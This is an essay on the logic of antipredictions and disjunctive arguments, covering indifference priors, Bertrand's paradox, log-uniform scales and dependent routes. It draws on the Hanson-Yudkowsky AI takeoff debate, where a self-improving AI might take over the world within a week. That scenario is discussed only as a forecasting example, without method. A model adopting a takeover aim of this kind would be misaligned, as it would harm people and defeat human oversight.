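# Disjunctive arguments and antipredictions in forecasting

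## What the two arguments say and where they come from

An antiprediction is a confident-sounding claim that an outcome will fall outside some range, made because that range is a small part of what could happen. A disjunctive argument says that an outcome is likely because any one of several routes would produce it. Forecasters use both when they have little direct evidence, and both are common in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will develop after that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, described both in a 9 December 2008 blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*.

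### The lottery player

Yudkowsky retells a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. An interviewer asked a man on the street what he thought his odds of winning were. The man said "fifty-fifty," reasoning that either he would win or he wouldn't.

He had divided the possibilities into "win" and "not win". This is a legitimate partition, meaning that it splits the outcome space (the full set of outcomes one considers possible) into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A probability distribution then gives each case a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The man's mistake was to assume that each case must get one half because there are two of them.

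In doing so he misapplied the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to cases we have no reason to tell apart. Older writers called it the Principle of Insufficient Reason, and John Maynard Keynes renamed it in 1921 to make it sound less arbitrary, as Weisberg explains in *Notes to Formal Epistemology* (2021). The man did have a reason to tell his two cases apart, because only one combination of numbers wins and all the others lose.

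In the older format of the UK lottery, players chose six numbers out of 49. Understanding Uncertainty's *Why does anyone win the lottery?* gives the number of possible combinations as 13,983,816. A fair machine is equally likely to draw any of them, so indifference makes sense when applied to combinations, and a single ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of matching all six numbers.

That figure is a prior, the probability one assigns before considering a given piece of evidence. Evidence is anything one would be more likely to see if one outcome were true than if another were. Suppose the first ball out of the machine matches a number on the ticket. Six of the 49 balls would have matched, so the ticket's chance of the jackpot rises by a factor of 49/6, or about eight, to one in 1,712,304. That is a large increase for one observation, but the ticket is still almost certain to lose.

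### From the lottery to a definition

Yudkowsky's model example of an antiprediction is "You won't win the lottery." An ordinary listener hears this as a bold claim and asks for proof. Yudkowsky argues that the listener focuses on a tiny part of the possible outcomes until it seems large, so saying that the outcome will fall outside it seems to require special knowledge. He applies the same explanation to predictions about whether aliens would have a human sense of humour and how long a self-improving AI would need.

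The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, later defined an antiprediction as a statement of confidence that "sounds startling, but actually isn't far from a maxentropy prior". A maximum-entropy prior is the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what one knows. In the wiki's example, one knows almost nothing about how long a process takes, so anything from nanoseconds to centuries seems possible on a logarithmic scale. The claim that the process is very unlikely to take "one to three years" sounds like inside information, but it follows only from how little of that scale the interval covers. The entry links the idea to "privileging the hypothesis", the site's name for fixating on one small region of the possibilities when no evidence favours it over many others.

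LessWrong's editors have disagreed about the meaning of "antiprediction". The edit history shows that for a time the entry applied the word to any confident claim that an event will not happen. One editor, Vladimir Nesov, defended this broader sense with the remark that "maxent is just methodology". A later editor restored the connection to a spread-out prior and complained that the opening sentence had been "completely wrong" for a long time.

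The narrower definition is the useful one, because an antiprediction is supposed to need almost no knowledge of the subject. People are confident that "the Earth will not stop rotating tomorrow" because they know some physics. Someone who knew no physics and had a very spread-out prior would have no grounds for such confidence. Another old LessWrong wiki entry made a different mistake by calling "it's impossible to win the lottery" an antiprediction and recommending it as more precise wording. Winning is possible, with a chance of one in fourteen million.

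### "Or" and "and"

A disjunctive argument shows that somebody will probably win a lottery, even though each ticket is almost certain to lose. Suppose there are N possible combinations, and the operator sells N tickets to buyers who pick at random. The chance that nobody wins the jackpot is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37 per cent for large N, so the chance that at least one ticket wins is about 63 per cent.

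In 1992 the Virginia state lottery had about seven million combinations, and the jackpot had rolled over to $27 million. According to Scientific American's *Powerball Lottery Winning Made Inevitable (If Not Easy)*, a consortium of 2,500 people put in roughly $3,000 each to try to buy every combination. Holding half the combinations gives a 50% chance of having the winning one, and holding all of them makes it certain. The probabilities add because two different combinations cannot both come up in the same draw. In most real disjunctive arguments, the routes overlap or depend on one another, so adding their probabilities gives too high a figure.

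Adding a claim with "or" never lowers the probability of the whole, and adding one with "and" never raises it. With two dice, the chance of a six on at least one die is 11 in 36, and the chance of a six on both is 1 in 36. A conjunctive forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps that must all happen.

People tend to find an argument less persuasive when it lists several alternatives, even though the alternatives make its conclusion more likely. Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that trial lawyers avoid arguing from disjunctions. Few prosecutors would tell a jury that the defendant killed to hide an embezzlement, or out of jealousy, or over a blocked promotion, because the list would sound indecisive, even if they had solid evidence for each motive and each led to the same verdict. Yudkowsky complains of the same effect in forecasting, where a writer who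 discusses several possibilities produces a longer text and seems less sure of the conclusion.

Dawes adds that disjunctions are "much more probable than are conjunctions". This is true when both are built from the same claims, but a disjunction can still be improbable. If three possible motives each have a 2 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is at most 6 per cent.

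### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky wrote the post late in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The exchange ran through November and December 2008 and later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about takeoff, the transition of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and in particular about whether a single AI could make that transition very quickly by improving itself. They called such a rapid takeoff "foom."

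Takeoff speed is separate from an AI timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Someone can expect advanced AI to come late and then take off in weeks, or to come soon and develop over decades. One timeline comes from the AI company Anthropic, which expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes to count that forecast as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot do any of the things it implies, such as automating AI research almost completely.

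On 10 December, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's position as the claim that one AI might grow within about a week from being unimportant to being strong enough to take over the world. He thought most AI researchers and growth economists would estimate much slower growth. Yudkowsky replied the next day that his argument would be just as strong if the process took two years.

Much of the quarrel was about method. Hanson held that forecasters should show that a concept works on familiar cases, where there is data to check it against, before using it to think about the distant future. Yudkowsky replied on 4 December that past data usually fit more than one concept. For example, the record of Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing power, could mean that computing power grows with calendar time, with investment, or with the effort of researchers who think at a fixed speed. These explanations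 lead to different predictions only when something changes, such as when computers start doing the research. Yudkowsky ended by asking what other tricks a forecaster could use. The post of 9 December offers disjunctive arguments and antipredictions as part of the answer, for someone who has to go beyond well-tested concepts. Yudkowsky claimed only to feel "slightly less nervous" about doing so with their help.

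The post's main disjunctive argument concerns a very fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky compresses it into three slogans short enough for a T-shirt:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, so what happens once computers do the research?
- Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains and very different powers, so the slope between them must be steep.
- A human brain has only four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

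Yudkowsky argues that any one of these, if true, could bring about a fast takeoff on its own. The post calls them disjunctive only "to some extent", and the hedge is needed because all three assume that more or better brainpower keeps bringing gains at about the human level. If that assumption is wrong, all three are weaker.

### "Allowed" and "likely"

In the same post, Yudkowsky recommends asking whether each possibility is allowed to happen or prohibited, because forecasters who ask "What will happen?" tend to settle on one story. He expects few outcomes to be forced.

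Yudkowsky used the method in an earlier post, of 3 December. The paths he considered allowed included one in which programmers with little insight build a fast but stupid AI that then improves itself past human level, and another in which programmers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability because it cannot improve itself. The prohibited paths included one in which a self-improving AI climbs to the level of a very smart human and stops there. Yudkowsky admitted that the smooth path, though allowed, seemed unlikely and would count somewhat against the analysis if it happened. So "allowed" covered both what he expected and what would have surprised him, and a list of allowed paths contains no probabilities.

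Hanson illustrated this gap with a hypothetical start-up that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that demand explodes in about half of them. He wrote that investors would be right to be unimpressed, since very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many of the models predict success. A reader commenting on the 9 December post similarly complained that when people said outcomes other than foom were possible, Yudkowsky kept replying with arguments that foom was possible, as if these showed it to be inevitable. In the same thread, Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world at under 1 per cent, and added that even 1 per cent would be serious. The complaint is fair up to a point, because a disjunctive argument needs some estimate of how likely each path is, as well as evidence that the path is possible.

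### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Antipredictions can also be misunderstood, because people may mistake "this outcome is unlikely" for "this outcome is hard to predict" or "some other outcome is likely".

Dawes described experiments that show the difference between an outcome being unlikely and being hard to predict. Isegoria's *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008) reproduces the passage. Subjects had to guess whether the next card would be red or blue when 70 per cent of the cards were blue and the order was random. They could not foresee where the red cards would fall, but blue was the more likely colour every time. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who guesses blue 70 per cent of the time and red 30 per cent, to match the deck, is right only 58 per cent of the time.

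An outcome can also be nearly certain when its details are impossible to predict. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give two examples in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, and that uncertainty makes it easy to predict that a given ticket will lose. Nobody can track the molecules of an ice cube in a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt.

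The lottery example only rules out an outcome, while the ice cube example gives a definite forecast. Under the laws of physics, nearly all the paths the molecules might take lead to a glass of water with no ice. Quirk finds the passage a good starting point but objects that the physics analogy suggests the certainty of a natural law, which is not justified for a forecast about AI.

If a range has a probability of 3 per cent, the probability of something outside it is 97 per cent. But that 97 per cent may be divided among many very different outcomes, so an antiprediction by itself doesn't show that any one of them is likely. Similarly, when a lottery ticket loses, some other combination has won, but beforehand none of the others was likelier than the one on the ticket.

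A reader pointed out this slip when LessWrong reran the 2008 post. In a comment in *An AI might go from infrahuman to transhuman*, the reader argued that "less than a week" is not quite an antiprediction about takeoff. "Less than a week or more than a century" would be one, and dropping the second half takes further evidence. Yudkowsky had supplied a further premise, that an AI on the slow path would lose out to another AI on a faster one. Someone could accept that the middle range is narrow and still reject this claim about competition between AI projects.

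Even saying that a range is unlikely requires a judgement about how much of the outcome space it takes up. In a lottery, anyone can work this out by counting combinations, because the machine makes them all equally likely. No such mechanism exists for the speed of a takeoff, and whether the range from a week to a century is narrow or enormous depends on whether one counts in years or in powers of ten.

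## How the choice of scale sets the number

Every antiprediction contains a small calculation, even when its author leaves it out. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the outcome space. For a duration, this means naming the shortest and longest times one considers possible.
2. Choose a measure, the rule that says how large each part of that space counts as being. One can measure durations in years, in powers of ten, or in other ways.
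3. Mark the target range, the outcomes that the antiprediction says will not happen.
4. Divide the size of the target range by the size of the whole space. This gives the probability of the target range, provided that one spreads probability evenly over the chosen measure.

The machine fixes the first two steps in a lottery, but a forecaster estimating a duration has to choose how to do them, and that choice can change the answer enormously.

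### From a nanosecond to a century

A forecaster who doesn't know even the rough size of a duration will often measure it in powers of ten. On this scale, the distance from one year to ten is the same as the distance from ten years to a hundred. Spreading probability evenly along it gives a log-uniform distribution, in which equal ratios get equal probability. If the outcome must lie between min and max, the probability that it lies between a and b is

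P(a to b) = ln(b/a) / ln(max/min)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The units cancel, so it makes no difference whether one enters seconds or years. The formula amounts to asking how many windows with the same ratio as the target would fit end to end into the whole range.

The example on LessWrong's wiki has a range from nanoseconds to centuries and a target of one to three years. If the limits are one nanosecond and one century, the range covers about 18.5 powers of ten, because a century is about 3.16 × 10^18 nanoseconds. The target covers a factor of three, which is 0.477 of a power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the target is therefore about 2.6 per cent of the range (0.477 / 18.5).

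Measuring the same range in years gives a similar figure, because the target takes up two of the hundred years, or 2 per cent. "One to three years" is therefore unlikely on both scales, but the process almost certainly takes less than a year on the log scale and more than three on the scale of years.

| Range | Scale | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond to 100 years | powers of ten | 89% | 2.6% | 8% |
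| 1 nanosecond to 100 years | years | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 1 month to 10 years | powers of ten | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| 1 month to 10 years | years | 9% | 20% | 71% |

The two scales agree about the target only because of where the window happens to fall. "Thirty to ninety years" also covers a factor of three, so the log scale again gives it 2.6 per cent, but the scale of years gives it 60 per cent. The claim that the process won't take thirty to ninety years is therefore an antiprediction on the log scale, but on the scale of years it is more likely to be false than true.

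The limits matter as much as the scale. Knowing that the process takes between a month and ten years raises the log-uniform share of the one-to-three-year window from 2.6 to 23 per cent, even though it adds no information about the window itself. Much weaker knowledge also raises the share. Ruling out everything under a second brings it to 5 per cent, and ruling out everything under a month brings it to about 15 per cent.

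Widening the limits of the scale shrinks the share that any given range takes up. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky argues that takeoff will probably not take between a week and a century, partly by using a scale that runs from the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, to the age of the universe. That scale covers about 61 powers of ten, and "one to three years" gets less than 1 per cent of it. But about 34 of those powers of ten lie below a nanosecond, in which a 2 GHz processor completes about two steps. Including times too short for any computer to finish anything makes the target look smaller but gives no evidence about whether takeoff will fall within it. Yudkowsky called his version of the timescale argument "pretty naive".

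He also wrote that the narrowness of human experience distorts our "metric on the answer space", meaning our measure. This is fair to say of the lottery player, because we know the correct measure for lottery balls. But we would need to know the correct measure for durations before we could say that someone's sense of them is distorted.

### Indifference and maximum entropy

The usual justification for a measure is the principle of indifference. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that Keynes stated the principle and immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions.

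Keynes gives the example of a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no more reason to think the cover is red than that it isn't, so we give red a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives black and blue one half each. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 1.

An obvious repair is to divide the possibilities as finely as one can before applying the principle. This works for two tossed coins. There are four detailed outcomes, and each gets a probability of a quarter. "One head" covers two of them, so it gets a half, while "no heads" and "two heads" get a quarter each. Norton points out that the method works here because we know how people toss coins. If the two coins are lying in a collector's display case, one may well show heads and the other tails, because the collector wants visitors to see both sides.

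The spectrum is continuous, so colours have no finest division. One could give equal probability to equal intervals of wavelength or, just as reasonably, of frequency, but the two give different probabilities. The intervals from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength. In frequency, the first is 150 terahertz wide and the second only about 70, so an even spread over frequency makes the first more than twice as likely.

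*Against Self-Location* (2024) notes that the problem can also arise with a finite number of outcomes, because the listed outcomes may not be the right ones to treat as equally likely. Norton gives the example of a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Somebody has picked a square, and we don't know how. The board looks the same turned on its side, so we have as much reason to be indifferent between the five rows as between the five columns. Indifference between rows gives the top and bottom squares a probability of 1/5 each, since each is a row by itself. Both are in the middle column, which must then have a probability of at least 2/5, but indifference between columns gives it only 1/5.

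LessWrong's definition of an antiprediction refers to a maximum-entropy prior, and this might seem to avoid the problem. Entropy, in this sense, is a number that says how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of case i. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy that still fits what one knows. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, presented it as the distribution that assumes the least. With n cases and no further information, it gives each case 1/n, just as indifference does.

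The method becomes more useful when we do know something. Suppose we learn that a die averages 4.5 over many throws instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities would produce that average. The one with the highest entropy favours the high numbers only as much as the average requires, with probabilities rising steadily from about 5 per cent for a one to about 35 per cent for a six.

For a continuous quantity such as a duration, the formula needs another ingredient. Jaynes replaced it with

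H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

where m(x) is a measure that has to come from somewhere else. If all we know is that x lies between two limits, the distribution with the highest entropy is simply proportional to m(x). A forecaster who puts in years gets an even spread over years, and one who puts in powers of ten gets a log-uniform distribution. Jaynes openly called this the shortcoming of the method. It means that "close to a maximum-entropy prior" is an incomplete description of any forecast about durations until the forecaster names the measure.

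### Bertrand's chord and van Fraassen's cubes

The best-known demonstration that indifference needs a chosen description comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in 1889. Take a circle and draw an equilateral triangle inside it, with all three corners on the circle. Now draw a random chord, meaning a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is it to come out longer than the triangle's sides? Bertrand offered three answers:

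- Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its far end lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, pick a point anywhere along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. A side of the triangle would cross the radius exactly halfway along, so the chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half. The answer is 1/2.
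- Pick any point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and the question does not specify which method to use. Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong and that the question was badly posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) contains a theorem that every answer from 0 to 1, not just these three, is consistent with the principle of indifference, because the principle strictly requires here only that turning the circle should make no difference.

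The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in the chapter *Indifference*, uses the simpler example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. What is the probability that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm? Spreading the probability evenly over edge length gives 1/2. But those same cubes are the ones with a face under 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, and an even spread over area gives 1/4. They are also the ones with a volume under 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, and an even spread over volume gives 1/8.

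The same thing happens with durations, because a duration can also be expressed as a rate. A process that takes between a month and ten years runs at between 12 and 0.1 completions a year. An even spread over years gives "under one year" a probability of 9 per cent, while an even spread over rates gives it 92 per cent. Critics of arguments about the goals of AI systems similarly object that one cannot count possible goals without first choosing how to describe them.

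Many writers have followed Bertrand in replying that the problem is incomplete and has an answer once we specify what is random. Van Fraassen agrees but thinks this amounts to giving up the principle, because the principle was supposed to supply a probability when information is missing, and it can't do that if we must first be told which quantity to spread the probability evenly over.

### Jaynes and the straws

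Jaynes thought this conclusion too hasty, since physicists had used indifference for a century with great success. James Clerk Maxwell correctly predicted the viscosity of gases by treating certain cases as equally possible, without any data on the positions and speeds of individual molecules. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) tried to say when such reasoning works. He recommended being indifferent between problems instead of between events. If a problem has an answer, the answer can't depend on anything the problem's statement leaves out.

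Jaynes pictured Bertrand's chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't say how big the circle is or exactly where it lies, so the answer must stay the same if we shrink the circle or shift it slightly. If the ends of the chords fell evenly around one circle, they would not fall evenly around a smaller circle inside it, which rules out 1/3. If the midpoints fell evenly over one circle, they would not fall evenly over a circle slightly to one side, which rules out 1/4. He showed that only one distribution passes both tests, and it gives 1/2.

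Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tested this by standing over a five-inch circle and tossing broom straws at it. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution very closely.

The experiment shows that the reasoning can predict a real outcome, but the outcome depends heavily on how the straws are tossed. Jaynes accepted that a sufficiently precise machine could toss them to produce any distribution. His prediction holds for a person whose aim is uncertain over an area much larger than the circle. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the method depends on how one selects the chord, just as the principle of indifference does. The same requirements lead to 1/4 if one throws a dart at the circle and uses the point it hits as the chord's midpoint, and to 1/3 if one picks each end of the chord with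 a spinner. Jaynes had already supplied most of the missing information by describing the experiment as tossing straws.

### Why durations might belong on a log scale

The same kind of argument provides the best general case for the log-uniform distribution. In his 1968 paper, Jaynes imagined two observers who time the same process with watches that run at different speeds. Neither has any idea of the time scale involved, so they know equally little and ought to use the same prior. But if one watch runs q times as fast as the other, their figures for the rate of the process differ by a factor of q. The prior f must therefore satisfy

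f(λ) = q f(qλ)

for every q, where λ is the rate. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ does this, and it gives equal probability to equal ratios.

Van Fraassen puts the result in terms of symmetry. The measure has to be uniform if moving the zero point should make no difference, as with positions along a line, where the choice of zero is arbitrary. If changing the unit should make no difference, the measure has to be log-uniform. This applies to quantities such as mass, volume and duration, which have a natural zero and can't go below it.

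The log-uniform distribution resolves some of the paradoxes. Inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm, so the distribution gives the same answer for durations as for rates. It also gives consistent answers for the cubes if they have a minimum size above zero. If a cube has an edge between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the edge is under 2 cm is ln 2/ln 3, or about 63 per cent, and so is the probability that a face has an area under 4 cm². The distribution still gives no answer for van Fraassen's original factory, where cubes can be arbitrarily small, because the logarithm of the edge length then has no lower bound.

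A forecast about durations therefore needs limits, and the argument about watches doesn't determine them. This gap is serious because the limits made the difference between 2.6 and 23 per cent. Worse, once we have limits, the argument no longer singles out the log scale. An even spread in years between a month and ten years is also unaffected by a change of watch, if we convert the limits too. It's hard to think of anyone who was ever completely ignorant about the time scale of a process they were trying to forecast, which weakens the defence that the limits only narrow down an earlier state of such ignorance.

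The log scale can also give conflicting answers when a problem involves adding quantities. The mathematician Richard von Mises asked about a glass that holds wine and water in unknown proportions. In van Fraassen's version, the glass contains 10 cc, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half is water. A log-uniform distribution over the share of water gives 27 per cent, while one over the ratio of wine to water gives 50 per cent. The answers differ because calculating the share involves adding the wine to the water, and addition doesn't keep equal ratios equal. Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method clearly to this problem.

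Forecasters run into this whenever they can choose the date from which to measure time. Suppose a project began ten years ago and will finish between 1 and 100 years from now. If we apply the log-uniform distribution to the time remaining, the probability that the project finishes in one to three years is 24 per cent. If we apply it to the project's total length, which is between 11 and 110 years, the probability of the same event is 7 per cent.

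### Starting from causes

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) that we should choose between descriptions by applying indifference to whatever explains the rest. In his simplest case, somebody draws a marble from a bag containing only red, blue or green marbles, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Is the probability that the lamp is on one half, because it is either on or off, or one third, because red is one of three colours? Nearly everyone will say one third, and Huemer's explanation is that the marble determines the state of the lamp.

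Huemer applies the rule to a driver who takes between one and two hours to cover 100 miles. The probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over durations. It is 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds, from 50 to 100 miles per hour. He chooses 2/3 because, for a fixed distance, the speed causes the duration.

By this reasoning, someone forecasting how long a fixed amount of work will take should start from rates, which gave 92 per cent to "under one year" in the example above. However, the rate has causes too, such as how many people are working and what equipment they have, and spreading probability evenly over those would give another figure. The amount of work may also be unknown. Huemer accepts that sometimes no description is more basic than another, and that sometimes we don't know which is the most basic. For example, chemists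 who reasoned from the properties of atoms would have had to start again when physicists discovered that atoms have parts. Huemer suggests using the most basic description we know of.

This is sensible advice, but it makes antipredictions less attractive. They were supposed to need hardly any knowledge of the subject, and Huemer's rule only helps someone who knows what causes what.

### Using several probabilities, or none

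Another response is to stop looking for a single correct prior. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley, James Joyce and others have developed versions of imprecise probability, which represents a person's uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one. If the distributions assign different probabilities to an outcome, its probability is a range.

A useful way to check an antiprediction is to test it on several distributions. Suppose a process takes between a nanosecond and a century, and we try distributions that are uniform over years, over powers of ten, and over rates. All three give a probability below 3 per cent that it takes one to three years, so the antiprediction holds for that range. The probability that it takes under one year varies from 1 per cent to almost 100, so the same reasoning can't show that the process will be fast. The probability that it takes thirty to ninety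 years varies from almost zero to 60 per cent, so the antiprediction fails for that range.

The approach's weakness is that someone has to decide which distributions belong in the set. A set that includes every possible scale will give nearly every outcome a probability range from 0 to 1, which can't support any antiprediction. *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View* argues for indifference over such very wide ranges.

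Norton goes further and argues that probability is the wrong tool for complete ignorance. He accepts that we should treat outcomes alike if we have no reason to prefer one to another, but he gives the same neutral value to every outcome that might or might not happen, including combinations of other outcomes. If we know nothing about how two coins came to be on display, "exactly one head" has the same support as "heads on the first coin and tails on the second", even though the first description covers more cases. These values don't add up as probabilities do. On Norton's view, complete ignorance about a duration supports "one to three years" exactly as much as "some other length of time", so it can't justify an antiprediction. His argument doesn't apply to lotteries, because we know how the machine works.

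### What makes one scale better than another

Every successful use of indifference involves some knowledge of how the outcome comes about. Tossed straws, thrown darts and spinners give different answers to Bertrand's question, and each answer is right for its own procedure. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) turns this into a rule that indifference should be applied at the level where the randomising happens. In the cube factory, the choice of scale would then depend on how the machines work. If a worker sets the distance between two blades without looking, an even spread over edge length is reasonable. If a faulty valve lets a random amount of molten iron into each mould, an even spread over volume is better.

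A process can also make a tiny part of the outcome space almost certain. In the 1730s, Daniel Bernoulli noted that the orbits of the six planets then known all lie within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator. An orbit could tilt by up to 90 degrees, so he gave each one a 1/12 probability of lying that close by chance, or about one in three million for all six. Someone who knew only the range of possible tilts could have used the same figures to antipredict, very confidently, that the orbits would not line up this way. They do line up, because the planets formed from a single rotating disc of gas and dust. Bernoulli took the small probability as evidence that chance was not responsible.

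Jaynes saw the same value in failed predictions. Around 1900, physicists found that Josiah Willard Gibbs's maximum-entropy methods gave wrong values for the heat capacities of materials. The failure was an early clue to quantum theory, because the calculations had left out the fact that atoms can have only certain separate levels of energy.

When forecasting a duration, it is most useful to know what determines how fast the process happens. A log scale makes sense for the lifetime of a radioactive atom of unknown type, because known half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. Once we identify the atom, we no longer need to choose a scale. If its half-life is one year, the probability that it decays between one and three years from now is 37.5 per cent, whether we measure time on a linear or a log scale.

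## How several routes to one outcome add up

A forecaster who makes a disjunctive argument doesn't have to choose a scale, because they estimate the probability of each route separately. But they then have to combine the estimates, and the result depends on how the routes are related. If five routes each have a 20 per cent chance, the outcome is certain when the routes are mutually exclusive, but has only a 20 per cent chance when they always occur together.

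### The arithmetic of "or"

If A and B are two routes to the same outcome, the probability that at least one of them works is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term removes the cases in which both routes work, because adding P(A) and P(B) counts those cases twice. With more than two routes, it is easier to work out how likely they are all to fail. If the routes are independent, so that the success or failure of some tells us nothing about the others, we can multiply their chances of failing:

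P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each of the five routes fails with probability 0.8. The probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the probability that at least one works is about 67 per cent.

This formula is wrong if the routes depend on one another. Even then, the probability that at least one route works is no lower than that of the most likely route and no higher than the sum of all their probabilities (or 1, if the sum is larger). It equals the lower limit when the other routes work only in cases where the most likely one also works, and it equals the sum when no two routes can both work.

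Most real cases lie between these limits, often because the routes share a cause. Suppose all five routes require a condition that holds half the time. When it holds, each route has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, and when it doesn't, they all fail. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46 per cent.

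| How the routes are related | Five routes at 20% each | Ten routes at 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 20% | 20% |
| They share a cause that is present half the time | 46% | 49.7% |
| They are independent | 67% | 89% |
| No two can work together | 100% | impossible |

In the shared-cause case, extra routes can never bring the total above 50 per cent, because half the time they all fail together. A sixth route would add less than two percentage points, compared with more than six if the routes were independent. Learning more about the shared cause is more useful than finding another route. If the probability of the shared cause were 60 per cent instead of 50, with each route's 40 per cent chance unchanged, the total for five routes would rise by nine points.

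A forecaster can allow for dependence by taking the routes in order and estimating how likely each one is to work if all the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the corresponding chances of failure then gives the chance that every route fails, however the routes are related. In the shared-cause example, the five routes have chances of working of 20, 15, 11, 7 and 5 per cent. The chances fall because each failure is evidence that the shared condition doesn't hold.

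Engineers make a disjunctive argument when they install backups, since they expect a plant to stay safe if at least one backup works. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all five would be one in ten billion. But their electrical control cables ran too close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five systems, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears*.

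The prosecutor in Robyn Dawes's example, who offers three alternative motives, has a similar problem. Each motive is a possible reason for the defendant to have killed the victim, but he can be guilty only if he was there. If the jurors have heard all the evidence and still see a 30 per cent chance that he was in another city, the probability of guilt can't exceed 70 per cent. So lawyers may have a good reason to avoid offering alternative motives. They may also have noticed that people are bad at judging disjunctions.

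### How people judge a list of routes

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between two gambles, one on a simple event and the other on a compound event made up of several simple ones. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probabilities of its parts. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

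If one marble in ten in a bag is red, and someone draws seven times, putting the marble back after each draw, the chance of drawing red at least once is 52 per cent, slightly better than the chance of heads on a coin toss. Someone whose estimate stays too close to the 10 per cent chance for a single draw will prefer to bet on the coin. If nine marbles in ten are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is only 48 per cent, but an estimate that stays too close to the 90 per cent chance for a single draw makes this look like a better bet than the coin.

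People can also underestimate a disjunction because they don't think of all the routes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), studied this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers showed some college students the full diagram and others a version with three of the six main branches missing. They asked each student to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and say how many belonged under each branch.

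Someone who sees a shortened diagram should count the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers calculated how large that category should have been by adding the shares that people who saw the full diagram gave to the missing causes and to "all other problems".

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
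|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first shortened diagram moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other" and gave the rest to the causes they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about two fifths. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh given these figures, though the comparison is rough because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.

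In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. Leaving routes off a list can therefore make the outcome itself seem less likely.

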